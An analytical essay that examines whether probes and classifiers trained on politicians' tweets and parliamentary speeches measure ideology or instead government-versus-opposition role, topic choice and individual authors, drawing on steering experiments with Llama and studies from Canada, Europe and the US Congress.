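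An invented example with two independent entries shows how. The Republican average exceeds the Democratic one by 1 on both entries, and the variance within each party is 0.2 on the first entry and 6 on the second. The mean-difference direction weights the entries equally, so the separation between the parties is 2/√(0.2 + 6) = 0.80, which gives an AUC of 0.715. The best weights divide each entry's gap by its variance, giving 5 and 1/6. The separation is then √(1/0.2 + 1/6) = 2.27, and the AUC is 0.946. Each AUC comes from a single direction, and both match Tam's figures almost exactly.

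It seems likely that the two parties' average activations differ in entries that also vary a lot for unrelated reasons, such as a tweet's length or its final link, and that the trained probe discounts this variation. If so, its weights are fitted to how congressional tweets vary, and chat messages vary in other ways. To test whether the activations encode party along several dimensions, one could remove the probe direction from them, train a second probe on the remainder and see whether it can still distinguish the parties.

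### The features behind the direction

To see what the direction consists of, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂₇₆₈d₃₂₇₆₈

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. There are eight times as many features as entries in the activation, but only 64 may be active at once. Tam's first autoencoders penalized activity without setting a limit, and more than 27,000 features were active on average. With the limit, a logistic regression on the features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, so the features preserve most of the partisan signal.

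Tam then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten features with the largest regression weights. Five of these features had a recognizable political theme. The table lists those five and one that did not favor either party, using the descriptions from both of her papers.

| Feature | Theme of its top 30 tweets | Split between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
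| 19268 | Voting rights and democracy | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition to Democratic policies | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican, 1 Democratic |
| 12677 | Abortion and guns, as matters of social justice | 28 Democratic, 2 Republican |
| 7612 | Heated rhetoric | 16 from one party, 14 from the other |

Tam calls the first five "ideological content features", but judging by their themes, they could represent something other than ideology. Feature 27872 could represent crime and inflation as topics, whatever position the author takes. Feature 9036 could represent being in opposition, since its target is the Biden administration.

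The themes also describe the features only loosely. *The Neutral Mask* describes feature 19268 as progressive legislative advocacy and doesn't mention voting rights. It also reports that feature 12677 responded to a prompt about a healthy breakfast in the version of the model without alignment training. Thirty tweets out of 190,491 show only what activates a feature most strongly. Its weaker responses, which are far more common, may follow a different pattern.

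Feature 7612 ranks high even though it responds to both parties, which should make it little help in telling them apart. Tam attributes the rank to how much the feature's activity varies. The feature may also correct for what other features pick up besides party. If feature 9036 responds partly to anger in general, subtracting a measure of anger leaves a clearer signal of party, so the regression can give a large weight to a feature that is uninformative on its own. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the feature, so the five recognizable features don't necessarily account for most of the probe's success. Retraining the regression without them would show how much they contribute.

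### What steering changed

Tam next changed the layer-18 activations while the model was generating text. In the ablation condition, she removed the activation's component along the probe direction. In the amplification condition, she pushed the activation left or right along that direction by 15 to 30 percent of its length. She used 150 prompts, all sentence beginnings about issues on which the parties disagree.

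On some prompts, the model's position reversed. When pushed left, it wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance, and when pushed right, it wrote that the policy would be "a nightmare for taxpayers". On other prompts, the wording changed more than the content. The model described Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" when pushed left and as part of "the radical left" when pushed right.

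The model also invented quotations from real people. It quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican who represented Alabama in Congress, as predicting that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20 to 30 percent. Tam could not trace such statements to anything the people had said. She finds that the speakers' politics fit the direction in which the model was pushed, but her examples from pushes to the right include Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who is not an obvious conservative.

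Tam prints ten amplified completions for contested issues, and three of them take the opposite side from the one expected. After a push to the right, the model cited three medical associations that oppose repealing Obamacare. After a push to the left, it had Barack Obama call enlarging the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, and after a push to the right, it argued that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges that amplification sometimes flipped the expected direction, but Tam doesn't give a count for all 150 prompts.

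Ablation also had uneven effects. It turned the sentence about Sanders into a neutral biography, but the model still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that the model may have its own political lean throughout its weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what she removed. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

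Steering also affected some questions with no explicit political content. When asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Steering did not change its advice on cars and home energy. Because a list of cities is not a policy position, the direction evidently includes associations between each party and certain places and people.

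Tam argues from these effects that the direction is more than a statistical artifact, but she doesn't report what pushes of the same strength along random directions would do. How far the effects apply to ordinary use depends on the size of the push. In *The Neutral Mask*, even the weakest push along the probe direction changed the score by well over ten times the distance between the average Democratic and the average Republican tweet. The difference between two users' messages may be much too small to have a similar effect.

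### From politicians to users

Tam writes that when the model infers a partisan tilt in the person it is talking to, its output follows that tilt. None of her experiments includes a person talking to the model. The model processed each politician's tweet in isolation, and in the steering experiments Tam changed the activations herself. Her conclusion requires ordinary people's messages to shift the activation along the probe's direction according to their politics, and far enough to change the answer. The short prompts in the follow-up have no identified author, so they don't test this either.

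Results from word-pair models give some reason to expect that probes trained on congressional tweets will be less accurate on other people's text. The model in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* performed worse on television news than on Congress, and an earlier model of the same kind reached a correlation of only 0.40 with newspapers' ideology.

Suitable text for a direct test already exists. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether users were closer to the Republicans or the Democrats from their posts on a debate website and comments on Reddit. Llama 3.1 8B did the same for the debate posts. Tam's probe could score the same posts. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers scripted users who reveal an identity over seven messages, then had the chatbot place each user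 on a scale from 0 to 10. With an open-weight model, one could record the activations during such a conversation and compare the probe's score with the model's own placement.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, addresses the separate question of whether a chatbot's answers follow its users' politics. The center surveyed 160 American ChatGPT users about their politics. Each then put the same election questions to their own account, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. This design can show whether stored information about a user changes the answers, but not which internal direction is responsible, because outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's activations.

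A probe can also learn about parties from sources other than politicians' posts. Ball and colleagues trained one probe per party on material from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, where parties state and explain their positions on short policy statements. They used the probes to find components of the model that raise the probability of a party's name, then measured how strongly those components were activated by descriptions of voters, including attributes such as age, education and income, and opinions on immigration and inequality. Across six national elections, the vote shares estimated from these activations were often closer to representative surveys than those implied by the model's output.

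This training material contains more issue positions than tweets do and far less campaign style, though the explanations still contain the parties' own phrasing. The comparison with surveys also includes actual voters, but only as groups. A model can forecast a party's share among older voters quite well without being able to tell which of them support it, and the voters in these tests wrote none of the text that the model processed.

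## Party rhetoric and the roles of government and opposition

The Republican feature that Tam linked to attacks on the Biden administration may partly reflect that Republicans were out of power at the time. While one party governs, party and role coincide, so any habit of speech associated with governing or opposing also helps predict the party label. For example, opposition politicians ask why the government has failed, while governing politicians announce progress. A classifier trained on party labels can reduce its errors by using these habits. Cross-validation within the same period cannot expose the problem, so the classifier has to be tested on speech from a period when the parties' roles are reversed.

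### The Canadian experiment

In *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?*, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2010) tried to tell liberals from conservatives in the Canadian House of Commons by their vocabulary, as others had done for the US Congress. They came to suspect that their classifier was instead distinguishing government from opposition, and used a change of government to test this.

In the 36th Parliament, the Liberals governed under Jean Chrétien and two conservative parties sat in opposition. Hirst and colleagues combined each member's speeches from September 1997 to May 2000 into one text, so no speaker could appear in both the training and the test data. They counted the words in each text, ignoring their order, and trained a support-vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. They analyzed debates on legislation separately from question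 period, when members question ministers, usually with hostile intent.

In English, the classifier correctly identified the party of 83.3 percent of members from their debates and 96.9 percent from question period. Labeling every member a Liberal would have been right 65.5 percent of the time. The higher accuracy for question period was already a reason to suspect that the classifier was detecting government and opposition roles, because nearly all the hostile questions come from the opposition and the answers come from ministers.

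The parties switched roles in the 39th Parliament (2006–08), with the Conservatives governing under Stephen Harper and the Liberals in opposition. A classifier trained and tested within this parliament reached 88.3 percent in question period, but its most distinctive words had changed. The table lists the top ten for each side, in order.

| | 36th Parliament | 39th Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | hon, member, we, opposite, quebec, housing, bloc, reform, québécois, women (in government) | conservatives, prime, conservative, immigration, mulroney, kyoto, admit, minority, promise, her (in opposition) |
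| Conservatives | prime, why, liberal, solicitor, farmers, finance, he, liberals, hrdc, banks (in opposition) | bloc, liberals, senate, violent, we, québécois, greenhouse, ndp, corruption, member (in government) |

Four Liberal words from the first period ("member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois") became Conservative words in the second, and "prime", as in "prime minister", went from Conservative to Liberal. The reasons are mostly procedural: a minister answers "the hon. member for Halifax West" and says "we" for the government, while the opposition addresses the prime minister.

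The word "Liberals", however, remained associated with Conservatives in both periods, because Conservatives name their opponents whether or not they are in power. Some of a party's rhetoric thus depends on whether it is in government and some on who its rivals are, and a change of government reveals only the first kind.

Hirst and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other parliament. They also trained classifiers to separate the governing party from the whole opposition, including the left-wing New Democratic Party and Bloc Québécois. The figures are the percentages of members classified correctly using English text with common words kept.

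| Training and test data | Question period | Debates | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 36th | 96.9 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| Within the 39th | 88.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 |
| Trained on 36th, tested on 39th | 43.3 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| Trained on 39th, tested on 36th | 34.5 | 36.2 | 65.5 |
| 36th, government against all opposition | 95.6 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| 39th, government against all opposition | 78.2 | 70.9 | 59.4 |

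The classifiers trained on the 36th Parliament scored between 43 and 50 percent on the 39th, in both languages and with or without the 500 most common words. Some members sat in both parliaments, which should have made the task easier.

### How far the Canadian results go

The scores don't quite establish Hirst's claim, in a later blog post, that the answers after the change of government were "systematically wrong". Liberals were the majority in the 36th Parliament but only 44.2 percent of the members tested in the 39th, so a classifier that called everyone a Liberal would have scored 44.2 percent. The six English results lie between 43.3 and 46.2 percent. In the other direction, calling everyone a Conservative would have scored 34.5 percent, the same as the English result for question period. A classifier that relied only on whether a party was in government or opposition, and recognized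 this as well as before, would have scored around 10 percent.

The new vocabulary may therefore have pushed nearly all the texts to one side of the boundary. AUC would help here, because a value well below 0.5 would mean that the classifier had reversed the parties, while a value above 0.5 would mean that it had kept some of its ability to tell them apart.

In the 36th Parliament, the pooled test put right-wing and left-wing opposition parties in one class, and accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9 to 95.6 percent. This shows that government and opposition speech are easy to tell apart even when the opposition has no common ideology. But the pooled classifier learned from new labels, so its success doesn't prove that the original classifier relied on the same words. The larger drop in the 39th Parliament, from 88.3 to 78.2 percent, is hard to attribute to ideology, since all the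 pooled parties there stood to the left of the Conservatives.

The experiment on emotion gives more direct evidence. Hirst and colleagues used a program to count positive and negative emotion words, and classified members by the difference between the two counts alone. In question period, this identified the party of 81.0 percent of members in the 36th Parliament, against a baseline of 60.5, and 72.2 percent in the 39th, against 56.8. Positive emotion indicated a Liberal in the 36th Parliament and a Conservative in the 39th. The method did poorly on the debates of the 39th Parliament, where its accuracy was only 59.1 percent.

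The speeches still showed some ideology. After Hirst and colleagues removed the 500 most common words, the classifier for the 36th Parliament still reached 92.9 percent accuracy in question period. The remaining Liberal words included policy words such as "housing" and "youth" and words of praise such as "congratulate" and "excellent". The conservative ones included policy words such as "taxpayer" and "premiums" and words of attack such as "resign" and "mismanage".

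They also trained a classifier on both parliaments together, using only members who had served in one of them. Each party then appeared in both roles, so the classifier could no longer infer a member's party from whether the member spoke for the government or the opposition. Accuracy in question period was still 81.7 percent, against a baseline of 51.9. Ideology may account for some of this, but so may the names of rivals and the controversies of each period. For members who had served in both parliaments, most of whom had therefore spoken in both roles, the classifier reached only 66.9 percent, against a baseline of 64.0.

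### Other parliaments

The European Parliament has no governing party and no formal opposition, so a classifier trained on its speeches has fewer cues about party status to learn. *Finding positions in parliamentary text* (Hirst, 2013) presents results that Hirst and his student Colin Morris obtained from the Parliament's English-language transcripts for 2000 to 2010. The results also appear in a 2014 version of the Canadian paper. The classifier distinguished left from right with 60 to 77 percent accuracy, depending on document length. In a sample with about equal amounts from the five largest party groups, it identified the correct group for 822 of 1,350 documents (61 percent), compared with about 20 percent for guessing.

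More of the distinctive words were about policy than in Canada, including "wages" and "privatisation" for the far left, "nuclear" and "organic" for the Greens, and "subsidiarity" and "taxes" for the center-right. Some words still reflected attack and defense, such as "shameful" for the liberal group and "congratulations" for the socialists. The comparison with Canada is not controlled, since the two chambers differ in many ways besides party status.

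The errors also don't follow a simple left–right order. The classifier mistook the center-left group for the center-right, and vice versa, more often than it mistook either for the other three groups combined. Hirst suspects that these two groups had less coherent vocabularies. They also shared the Parliament's presidency from 2004 onward, so both may have had something like a governing role.

The two parties that led Danish governments between 2014 and 2022 swapped roles during that period, so each party's speeches in government can be compared with its speeches in opposition. Navarretta and Hansen (2024), in *Government and Opposition in Danish Parliamentary Debates*, counted hedging adverbs such as "maybe" and "probably" in speeches from those years. These made up about 0.42 percent of the words in government speeches and 0.51 percent in opposition speeches. The Social Democrats and the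 Liberals each hedged less when they led the government than when they opposed it. The difference is small, but stable ideological differences between the parties can't explain it.

ParlaMint, a collection of speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments, lets researchers study role and ideology side by side. Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) used it to build a dataset with two labels, described in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*. "Orientation" records whether the speaker's party is on the left or the right, and "power" records whether it is in government. They replaced party names with a placeholder and took at most 20 speeches from any speaker.

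The baseline is a logistic regression on short strings of letters. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of a class's speeches that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right, averaged here over the two classes. Random guessing gives about 50 percent. The published test scores average 57 percent for orientation (left or right), over 28 parliaments, and 63 percent for power (government or opposition), over 25. Even a crude classifier can therefore detect a party's role about as well as its side of the spectrum, though the two scores come from different sets of speeches.

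Speaker identity also confounds the power scores. Ideally, every speaker in the test set would appear in the training set in the opposite role, so that recognizing the person would lead to the wrong answer. Only Austria, Slovenia and Ukraine met this condition, and their power scores average 55 percent. In Galicia, Hungary and Poland, where no speaker changed roles, the average is 77 percent, even though they had less training data on average. A classifier trained on power can evidently learn to recognize parties or their members, just as one trained on party can learn power. Party status may therefore be harder to detect by itself than the Canadian figures suggest, although single speeches also contain less evidence than everything a member said over several years.

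Better models have improved the scores somewhat. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used a newer version of the data, with no speaker in both the training and test sets. The best entry for orientation used a language model's representations of the speeches, much as a probe does, and reached an F1 of 0.660 against a baseline of 0.570. The best entry for power used only the frequencies of short sequences and reached 0.703 against a baseline of 0.626.

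The best orientation score for British speeches was much higher, at 0.827. But the Conservatives led the government throughout the main period the collection covers, 2015 to 2022, so "right" and "in government" were almost the same label. A high score therefore can't show whether a model has learned to detect a speaker's orientation or whether the speaker's party is in government.

### Controlling for party status

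Another approach is to record each speaker's role and let the model account for it. Rheault and Cochrane, in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, trained a small neural network to predict each word of a speech from the 20 words on either side and from facts about the speaker. Every word and every fact has a vector, and the network combines them:

z ∝ Σβᵥ + ζ + γ

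Here the βᵥ are the vectors of the surrounding words, ζ is the vector of the speaker's party in that parliament, and γ is the vector of the speaker's role. The network uses z to compute a probability for each word that could fill the gap. If ministers of every party say "we are investing", γ can raise the probability of those words, which leaves ζ to represent what distinguishes one party from another. Rheault and Cochrane call the ζ vectors party embeddings. They find the direction along which these vectors differ most and take a party's position along it as its ideology.

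For Britain, the role variable records whether the speaker was in the cabinet. For Canada, the model also includes whether the speaker's party governed and which province the speaker represented. The resulting positions correlate with political scientists' ratings of the parties at 0.910 in Britain and 0.869 in Canada. Measuring how much the controls contributed would require comparing these correlations with those from the same model without the controls.

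The control for governing parties can't reliably separate ζ from the governing part of γ, because a party usually governs for a whole parliament or not at all, so the two nearly always occur together. One could add any vector c to γ and subtract it from the ζ of every governing party, and the predictions would stay the same. Training probably puts much of the shared language into γ, because speeches from every government update it, but the equation doesn't require this. The cabinet variable avoids the problem, since only some members of a governing party are ministers, but it misses the way the party's other members defend the government. In the British results, the second most important direction still separates government from opposition.

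The US model has no such control. It includes each party in each Congress, and each Congress by itself, but not which party held the presidency.

### Whether Congress is different

Hirst and colleagues speculate that their finding may apply less to the United States. American parties have weaker discipline, and the president and cabinet don't sit in Congress, so its members may spend more time on the substance of policy. There is some evidence for this speculation.

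*Language and Ideology in Congress* (2011), by Daniel Diermeier and colleagues, used the same kind of classifier on US Senate speeches and predicted senators' ideological positions with 92 percent accuracy. Cultural terms separated the two sides better than economic ones. Liberals said "gay" where conservatives said "homosexual", a difference that has little to do with who governs. The speeches also date from 1989 to 2005, when the presidency changed parties twice, so neither side was always in opposition. But Hirst and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the study, 44 of the 50 senators in the test set were also in the training data, and that accuracy for moderates fell as low as 52 percent.

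Differences within a party provide a further test, because all its members have the same party status. Rheault and Cochrane fitted a version of their model with a vector for each senator in the Congress of 2015–17. It put 80.8 percent of pairs of senators in the same order as their DW-NOMINATE scores. With 54 Republicans and 44 Democrats, half of all pairs are from different parties. Even if the model ordered all of those correctly, it must also have ordered about 62 percent of the same-party pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Congressional speech therefore contains some information about voting records that party status can't explain, though not much by this measure.

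Congress may not be so different. If Canen and colleagues' estimate for 2018 is right, its party discipline is no longer weak. Politicians can also speak as defenders or critics of an executive elected separately from the legislature. Brazil elects its president this way, and Navarretta and Hansen cite a study of its Senate by Izumi and Medeiros in which positive and negative sentiment mostly divided government from opposition. Izumi and Medeiros had expected it to divide left from right.

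### The presidency and the tweet probe

Twitter has no equivalent of question period, and members of Congress can criticize the president there at any time. The tweets in Tam's dataset cover the end of Barack Obama's presidency, all of Donald Trump's first term and the first two years of Joe Biden's. Each party spent part of that period in opposition, which could have kept her probe from confusing party with being in government or opposition. Whether it did depends on how the tweets are distributed across those years.

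Suppose that the party out of power uses more opposition language than the other by an amount g, and that a share p of the tweets date from Democratic presidencies. Republicans then use more of it by g in those tweets and less of it by g in the rest. Over the whole dataset, the Republican average exceeds the Democratic one by

pg − (1 − p)g = (2p − 1)g

If p is 0.5, the difference between government and opposition language cancels out. If tweets were spread evenly over the months, p would be about 0.38, and opposition language would be a weak sign of a Democrat. If three quarters of the tweets came from Democratic presidencies (p = 0.75), opposition language would be a sign of a Republican, at half its full strength. The feature for attacks on the Biden administration fits p = 0.75 better, but it is only one feature, and the probe may give Democratic attacks on Trump a separate weight.

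The activations probably represent whom a tweet attacks as well as its hostile tone. A linear probe could then learn that attacks on Biden are Republican and attacks on Trump are Democratic, and the two associations would not cancel out. Such a probe would still work after a change of president as long as the same names remained in use, much as "liberals" continued to mark Conservative speech in Canada. But it would have learned party rhetoric more than policy positions.

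In the first section's invented example, the probe had learned a mixture, and party status contributed 1.00 to a total of 3.00. If the parties swapped roles and nothing else changed, that contribution would become −1.00, the total would fall to 1.00, and the AUC would fall from 0.89 to about 0.66. The probe would still rank the parties better than chance, and its user might attribute the drop to new topics.

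Party status is therefore a plausible part of what the tweet probe learned, but nobody has yet shown that it is. Tam cross-validates over the whole period at once and doesn't compare presidencies. One could start by training a probe on tweets from Trump's first term and testing it on tweets from Biden's.

The answer would affect how the probe scores people who hold no office. Republicans regained the presidency in January 2025, so a chatbot user who complains about "this administration" in 2026 is more likely to be a Democrat than one who did so in 2022. If the probe scores complaints about the government as Republican, it will move that user's score in the wrong direction.

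## Topics and individual authors

Testing a probe across a change of president would show how far it depends on the language of opposition, but not whether it depends on the subjects politicians raise or on who they are, because those can stay the same when the president changes. One party may mention the border more than the other every year, and a senator may keep praising the same harbor town. Both habits help predict party without revealing a view on any policy.

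### Guessing the party from one minute of speech

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, asked how easily a listener could tell a member's party from what the member says on the floor of Congress. They cut the speeches of 1873 to 2016 into pairs of adjacent words, dropped procedural language, and kept about 508,000 distinct phrases. Suppose that phrase j makes up a share qᴿⱼ of Republican speech and qᴰⱼ of Democratic speech. A listener who begins by thinking the parties equally likely, and then hears phrase j, should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

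ρⱼ = qᴿⱼ / (qᴿⱼ + qᴰⱼ)

Partisanship is the probability that this listener gives, on average, to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ qᴿⱼ ρⱼ + ½ Σ qᴰⱼ (1 − ρⱼ)

For example, suppose only two phrases exist. Republicans say "death tax" three times out of four and "estate tax" the rest of the time, and Democrats do the reverse. Either phrase makes the listener 75 percent confident in one party, and the speaker belongs to that party three times out of four, so π = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

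After hearing a minute of speech, or about 33 phrases, the listener would on average give the true party a probability of 54 percent in 1873–75, 57 percent in 1989–90 and 73 percent in 2007–09. Gentzkow and colleagues also call these figures the chance of guessing correctly. This holds for a listener who guesses each party with the probability they assign to it, but one who always guesses the more likely party would be right more often (75 percent of the time instead of 62.5 in the example). The 73 percent is therefore not directly comparable with a classifier's accuracy or with the AUC of Tam's probe.

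Putting the observed phrase shares directly into the formula greatly exaggerates partisanship. A phrase used only once in a Congress is counted as belonging entirely to one party, even if party has no influence on how people speak. If both parties speak equally much and phrases occur n times on average, this method gives about ½ + 1/(2n) when the true value is ½. The phrase totals in *Supplement to Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019) imply roughly 5 uses per phrase in 1873–75 and 16 in 2007–09, so the method would give about 0.60 for the first Congress and 0.53 for the second if the parties spoke exactly alike. The real effect of a single phrase is much smaller than either error, so the uncorrected figures make language seem more partisan in the 1870s than today.

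Gentzkow and colleagues corrected this in two ways. One estimator uses everyone else's speech to measure how partisan each speaker's phrases are. The other, which they prefer, shrinks the estimated party differences toward zero and adjusts for the speaker's state, region, sex and chamber, and for whether the speaker's party held the majority. As a check, they assigned parties to speakers at random. Both estimators then gave values close to ½ throughout, while simple counting gave values far above ½.

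### Topic and wording

To separate topic from wording, they used keywords to define 22 topics, such as taxes, defense and immigration. Between-topic partisanship is what the listener learns about the speaker's party from a phrase's topic alone, and within-topic partisanship is what the listener learns from the phrase itself when both parties speak on the same topic. Topic revealed much less about party than wording did, and most of the rise since the early 1990s came from wording. The largest increases were in immigration, crime and religion.

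This makes it less likely that a classifier trained on floor speeches mainly learns who talks about what. But a broad topic can include several subjects. In 2007–08, for instance, typical Republican phrases on energy included "natural gas" and "outer continental" (shelf), while Democrats said "oil company". Offshore drilling and the conduct of oil companies are different subjects, but if both are grouped under energy, the difference looks like one of wording.

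Floor debate also limits the choice of topic, since members of both parties speak on whatever bill is before them, whereas on Twitter they choose their own topics. Topic may therefore contribute more to Tam's probe than to these estimates. That part of the signal may not carry over to ordinary users, who have different reasons for raising an issue.

### Why wording is not a policy position

"Death tax" and "estate tax" are names for the same tax, and a person can support or oppose it under either name. A speaker's choice of name hints at their opinion because opponents of the tax promoted "death tax". But this link depends on a party's communication strategy, which can change while its policy stays the same.

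The partisanship of congressional speech began to rise sharply after the 1994 election, when Republicans campaigned on the Contract with America, a platform whose language the consultant Frank Luntz had helped to craft with focus groups and polls. By then both parties had set up groups in Congress to coordinate their members' messages, and the Republican group aimed to "develop ideas and phrases to be used by all Republicans". Gentzkow and colleagues think this strategic use of language probably explains the timing of the rise. The partisan gap in roll-call voting, by contrast, was about as wide around 1900 as it is now, and its current growth began around 1950.

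A phrase can indicate a different political position from the one a reader would expect. In 1987–88, "minimum wage" was among the ten most Republican phrases. Republicans used it an estimated 37 times per 100,000 phrases, compared with 19 for Democrats. It later became a Democratic phrase. The first phrase on the Democratic list for 2007–08 is "dog coalition", from the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of the party's more conservative House members. Mentioning it strongly suggested that a speaker was a Democrat, but was weak evidence that the speaker was liberal.

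Individual members' speech and votes also agree mainly because both follow party. Across all Congresses, the correlation between how Republican a member sounds and the member's DW-NOMINATE score is 0.537. Controlling for party reduces it to 0.129, which is less than 2 percent of the remaining variance. The party-controlled correlation rises to 0.212 among members who spoke at least 1,000 phrases per Congress on average, so sparse data partly explain why it is low. *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2022) fits another model to Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017, and the speaker positions it estimates also mostly reflect the difference between the parties.

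A classifier can recognize a politician's general outlook on an issue from a speech and still be wrong about their position on the bill being debated. Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier (2010), in *Vocabulary Choice as an Indicator of Perspective*, classified speeches by members of Congress on a bill to ban a late-term abortion procedure. They labeled members pro-choice or pro-life using advocacy groups' ratings of their votes on abortion, and left out 22 members with mixed records. Most of their models reached 96 or 97 percent accuracy, and one did about as well with only 250 words as with the full vocabulary. They didn't use votes on the bill itself as labels because some pro-choice members supported it. Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, told the House that he was pro-choice but believed "late-term abortions are wrong".

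### When the training data include the same person

Beigman Klebanov and colleagues kept all of a member's speeches in the same fold, so the abortion classifier was never tested on speakers from its training data. Otherwise, a classifier can learn that a certain person is a Republican and then predict the party by recognizing that person. Machine-learning researchers use the term "leakage" for this kind of overlap between training and test data.

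The same researchers measured a similar effect with articles from websites for and against the death penalty. When articles from each site could appear in both the training and test data, their best model was 98 percent accurate. When the test articles came from sites not in the training data, the same kind of model was 83 percent accurate. The second model also had somewhat less training data, but the researchers attribute the near-perfect score mainly to features of the individual sites.

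Leakage also makes the 92 percent accuracy in *Language and Ideology in Congress* hard to interpret. Diermeier and colleagues used only the 25 most liberal and 25 most conservative senators in each Congress, and treated a senator in two Congresses as two separate examples. A classifier that recognized the 44 test senators who were also in the training data, and guessed at random on the other six, would get 47 right on average, or 94 percent. The score alone cannot rule out that the classifier worked by recognition, though it doesn't show that it did. In his slides, Hirst calls the accuracy of up to 94 percent reported in an earlier version of the study "artificially high" because of this overlap.

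The earlier version's poor results on moderates are also ambiguous. Moderates on both sides may speak alike. But nearly all of them belong to a party, and a classifier that had learned a vocabulary shared by the whole party should have done better than chance. The classifier may instead have learned the language of the most committed senators, or of particular senators.

Yu, Kaufmann and Diermeier (2008), in *Classifying Party Affiliation from Political Speech*, reduced the problem of classifiers recognizing individual speakers by training on one chamber and testing on the other. Hirst and colleagues report that Yu et al. classified all members of the 2005 Congress by party, with 80.1 percent accuracy in the House and 86.0 percent in the Senate. A classifier trained on the House also worked on senators of the same year, so it must have learned more than who the representatives were. A classifier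 trained on the Senate did not work on the House, although accuracy within a single chamber was higher for the Senate.

One possible reason is chamber size. The House has 435 members and the Senate 100, so one senator's habits have more influence on what a classifier learns. *A longitudinal study of language and ideology in Congress* (Yu and Diermeier, 2010) found the same asymmetry when predicting ideology over a longer period. It also found the House consistently more divided than the Senate, so another possible reason is that House speeches provide clearer examples of each side.

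The House classifier did better on recent Senates than on older ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the issues, or the ideological makeup of Congress, had changed. Accuracy falls further when more time separates the training and test speeches. Argamon and Dunn, in *Predicting Political Ideology from Congressional Speeches*, trained a classifier on speeches from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on the Congress that began in 1997. It correctly identified 60 percent of Democratic speeches and 49 percent of Republican ones, an average of 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The classifier judged single speeches, many of them short, and the presidency had changed parties between the two periods, so changes in topic explain only part of the failure.

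### One senator's tweets in two kinds of split

Assigning tweets to folds at random almost guarantees leakage, because the probe trains on some of a politician's tweets before it scores the rest. If a politician has only ten tweets and there are five folds, the chance that all ten land in the same fold is about one in two million.

A linear probe could learn to recognize individual politicians. Llama's activations have far more entries than there were politicians in Congress during the years Tam's tweets cover, so some weight vector will almost always give each politician's average activation any chosen score. The probe could then place most politicians on the correct side even if members of the same party shared no language. In practice, tweets vary widely around each author's average, and shared party language is easier to learn, so the probe surely doesn't rely only on recognizing individuals,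 though it could do so in part.

Removing names from the text would not solve this. Gentzkow and colleagues dropped every phrase that contained a member's surname or a state's name, but local projects still appear among the most partisan phrases. "Cove creek", the site of a proposed dam, was a Republican phrase in 1927–28. Almost only Democrats used "calumet region" in 1947–48, and almost only Republicans used "antelope island" in 1967–68. Phrases like these probably come from a few members with an interest in the place.

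In an invented example, a Republican senator from a fishing state uses language common to her party in 40 percent of her tweets, and a probe labels those correctly 90 percent of the time. The other 60 percent are about harbors, lobster prices and high-school hockey, and end with her usual "Onward!". A probe trained on other tweets by her labels 95 percent of these correctly, while a probe trained on none of her tweets does no better than chance.

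| Treatment of her tweets | Party language (40%) | Personal habits (60%) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at random across folds | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kept in one fold | 90% | 50% | 66% |

The 93 percent is an estimate of how accurately the probe would label the senator's next tweet after training on hundreds of others. For a Republican who is not in the training data, the estimate is 66 percent. Both estimates are valid, but only the second is relevant to chatbot users, since none of them are in the training data. Even that figure does not measure ideology, because the language the party shares may consist of favorite topics and attacks on the president.

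Her score in the second row could also fall below 66 percent. If the state's other senator is a Democrat who tweets about the same harbors, the probe will have learned to associate lobster with Democrats. If he is a Republican, her score will be too high. Keeping each state in one fold would reveal this inflation, but keeping each author in one fold will not.

One could repeat the random-label check on Tam's probe, with politicians in place of speakers, by assigning each politician a random party and labeling all of that politician's tweets with it. With random folds, any AUC clearly above 0.5 would then come from recognizing authors.

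### Sex, race, region and religion

Authors in different folds can still share traits that predict party. Argamon and Dunn trained separate classifiers for members' voting scores, parties and several personal traits. They computed how much each of about 5,000 text features, such as word pairs and grammatical patterns, reduces uncertainty about a label, then correlated these values between labels. A high correlation means the features useful for one label are also useful for the other.

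| | Religion | Sex | Region | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting score | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Party | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The features that predict voting scores overlap substantially with those that predict religion, sex and region, and somewhat less with those that predict race. Argamon and Dunn leave open whether the ideology classifier detects how certain social groups speak, or the classifiers for social traits detect ideology because those groups lean toward one party.

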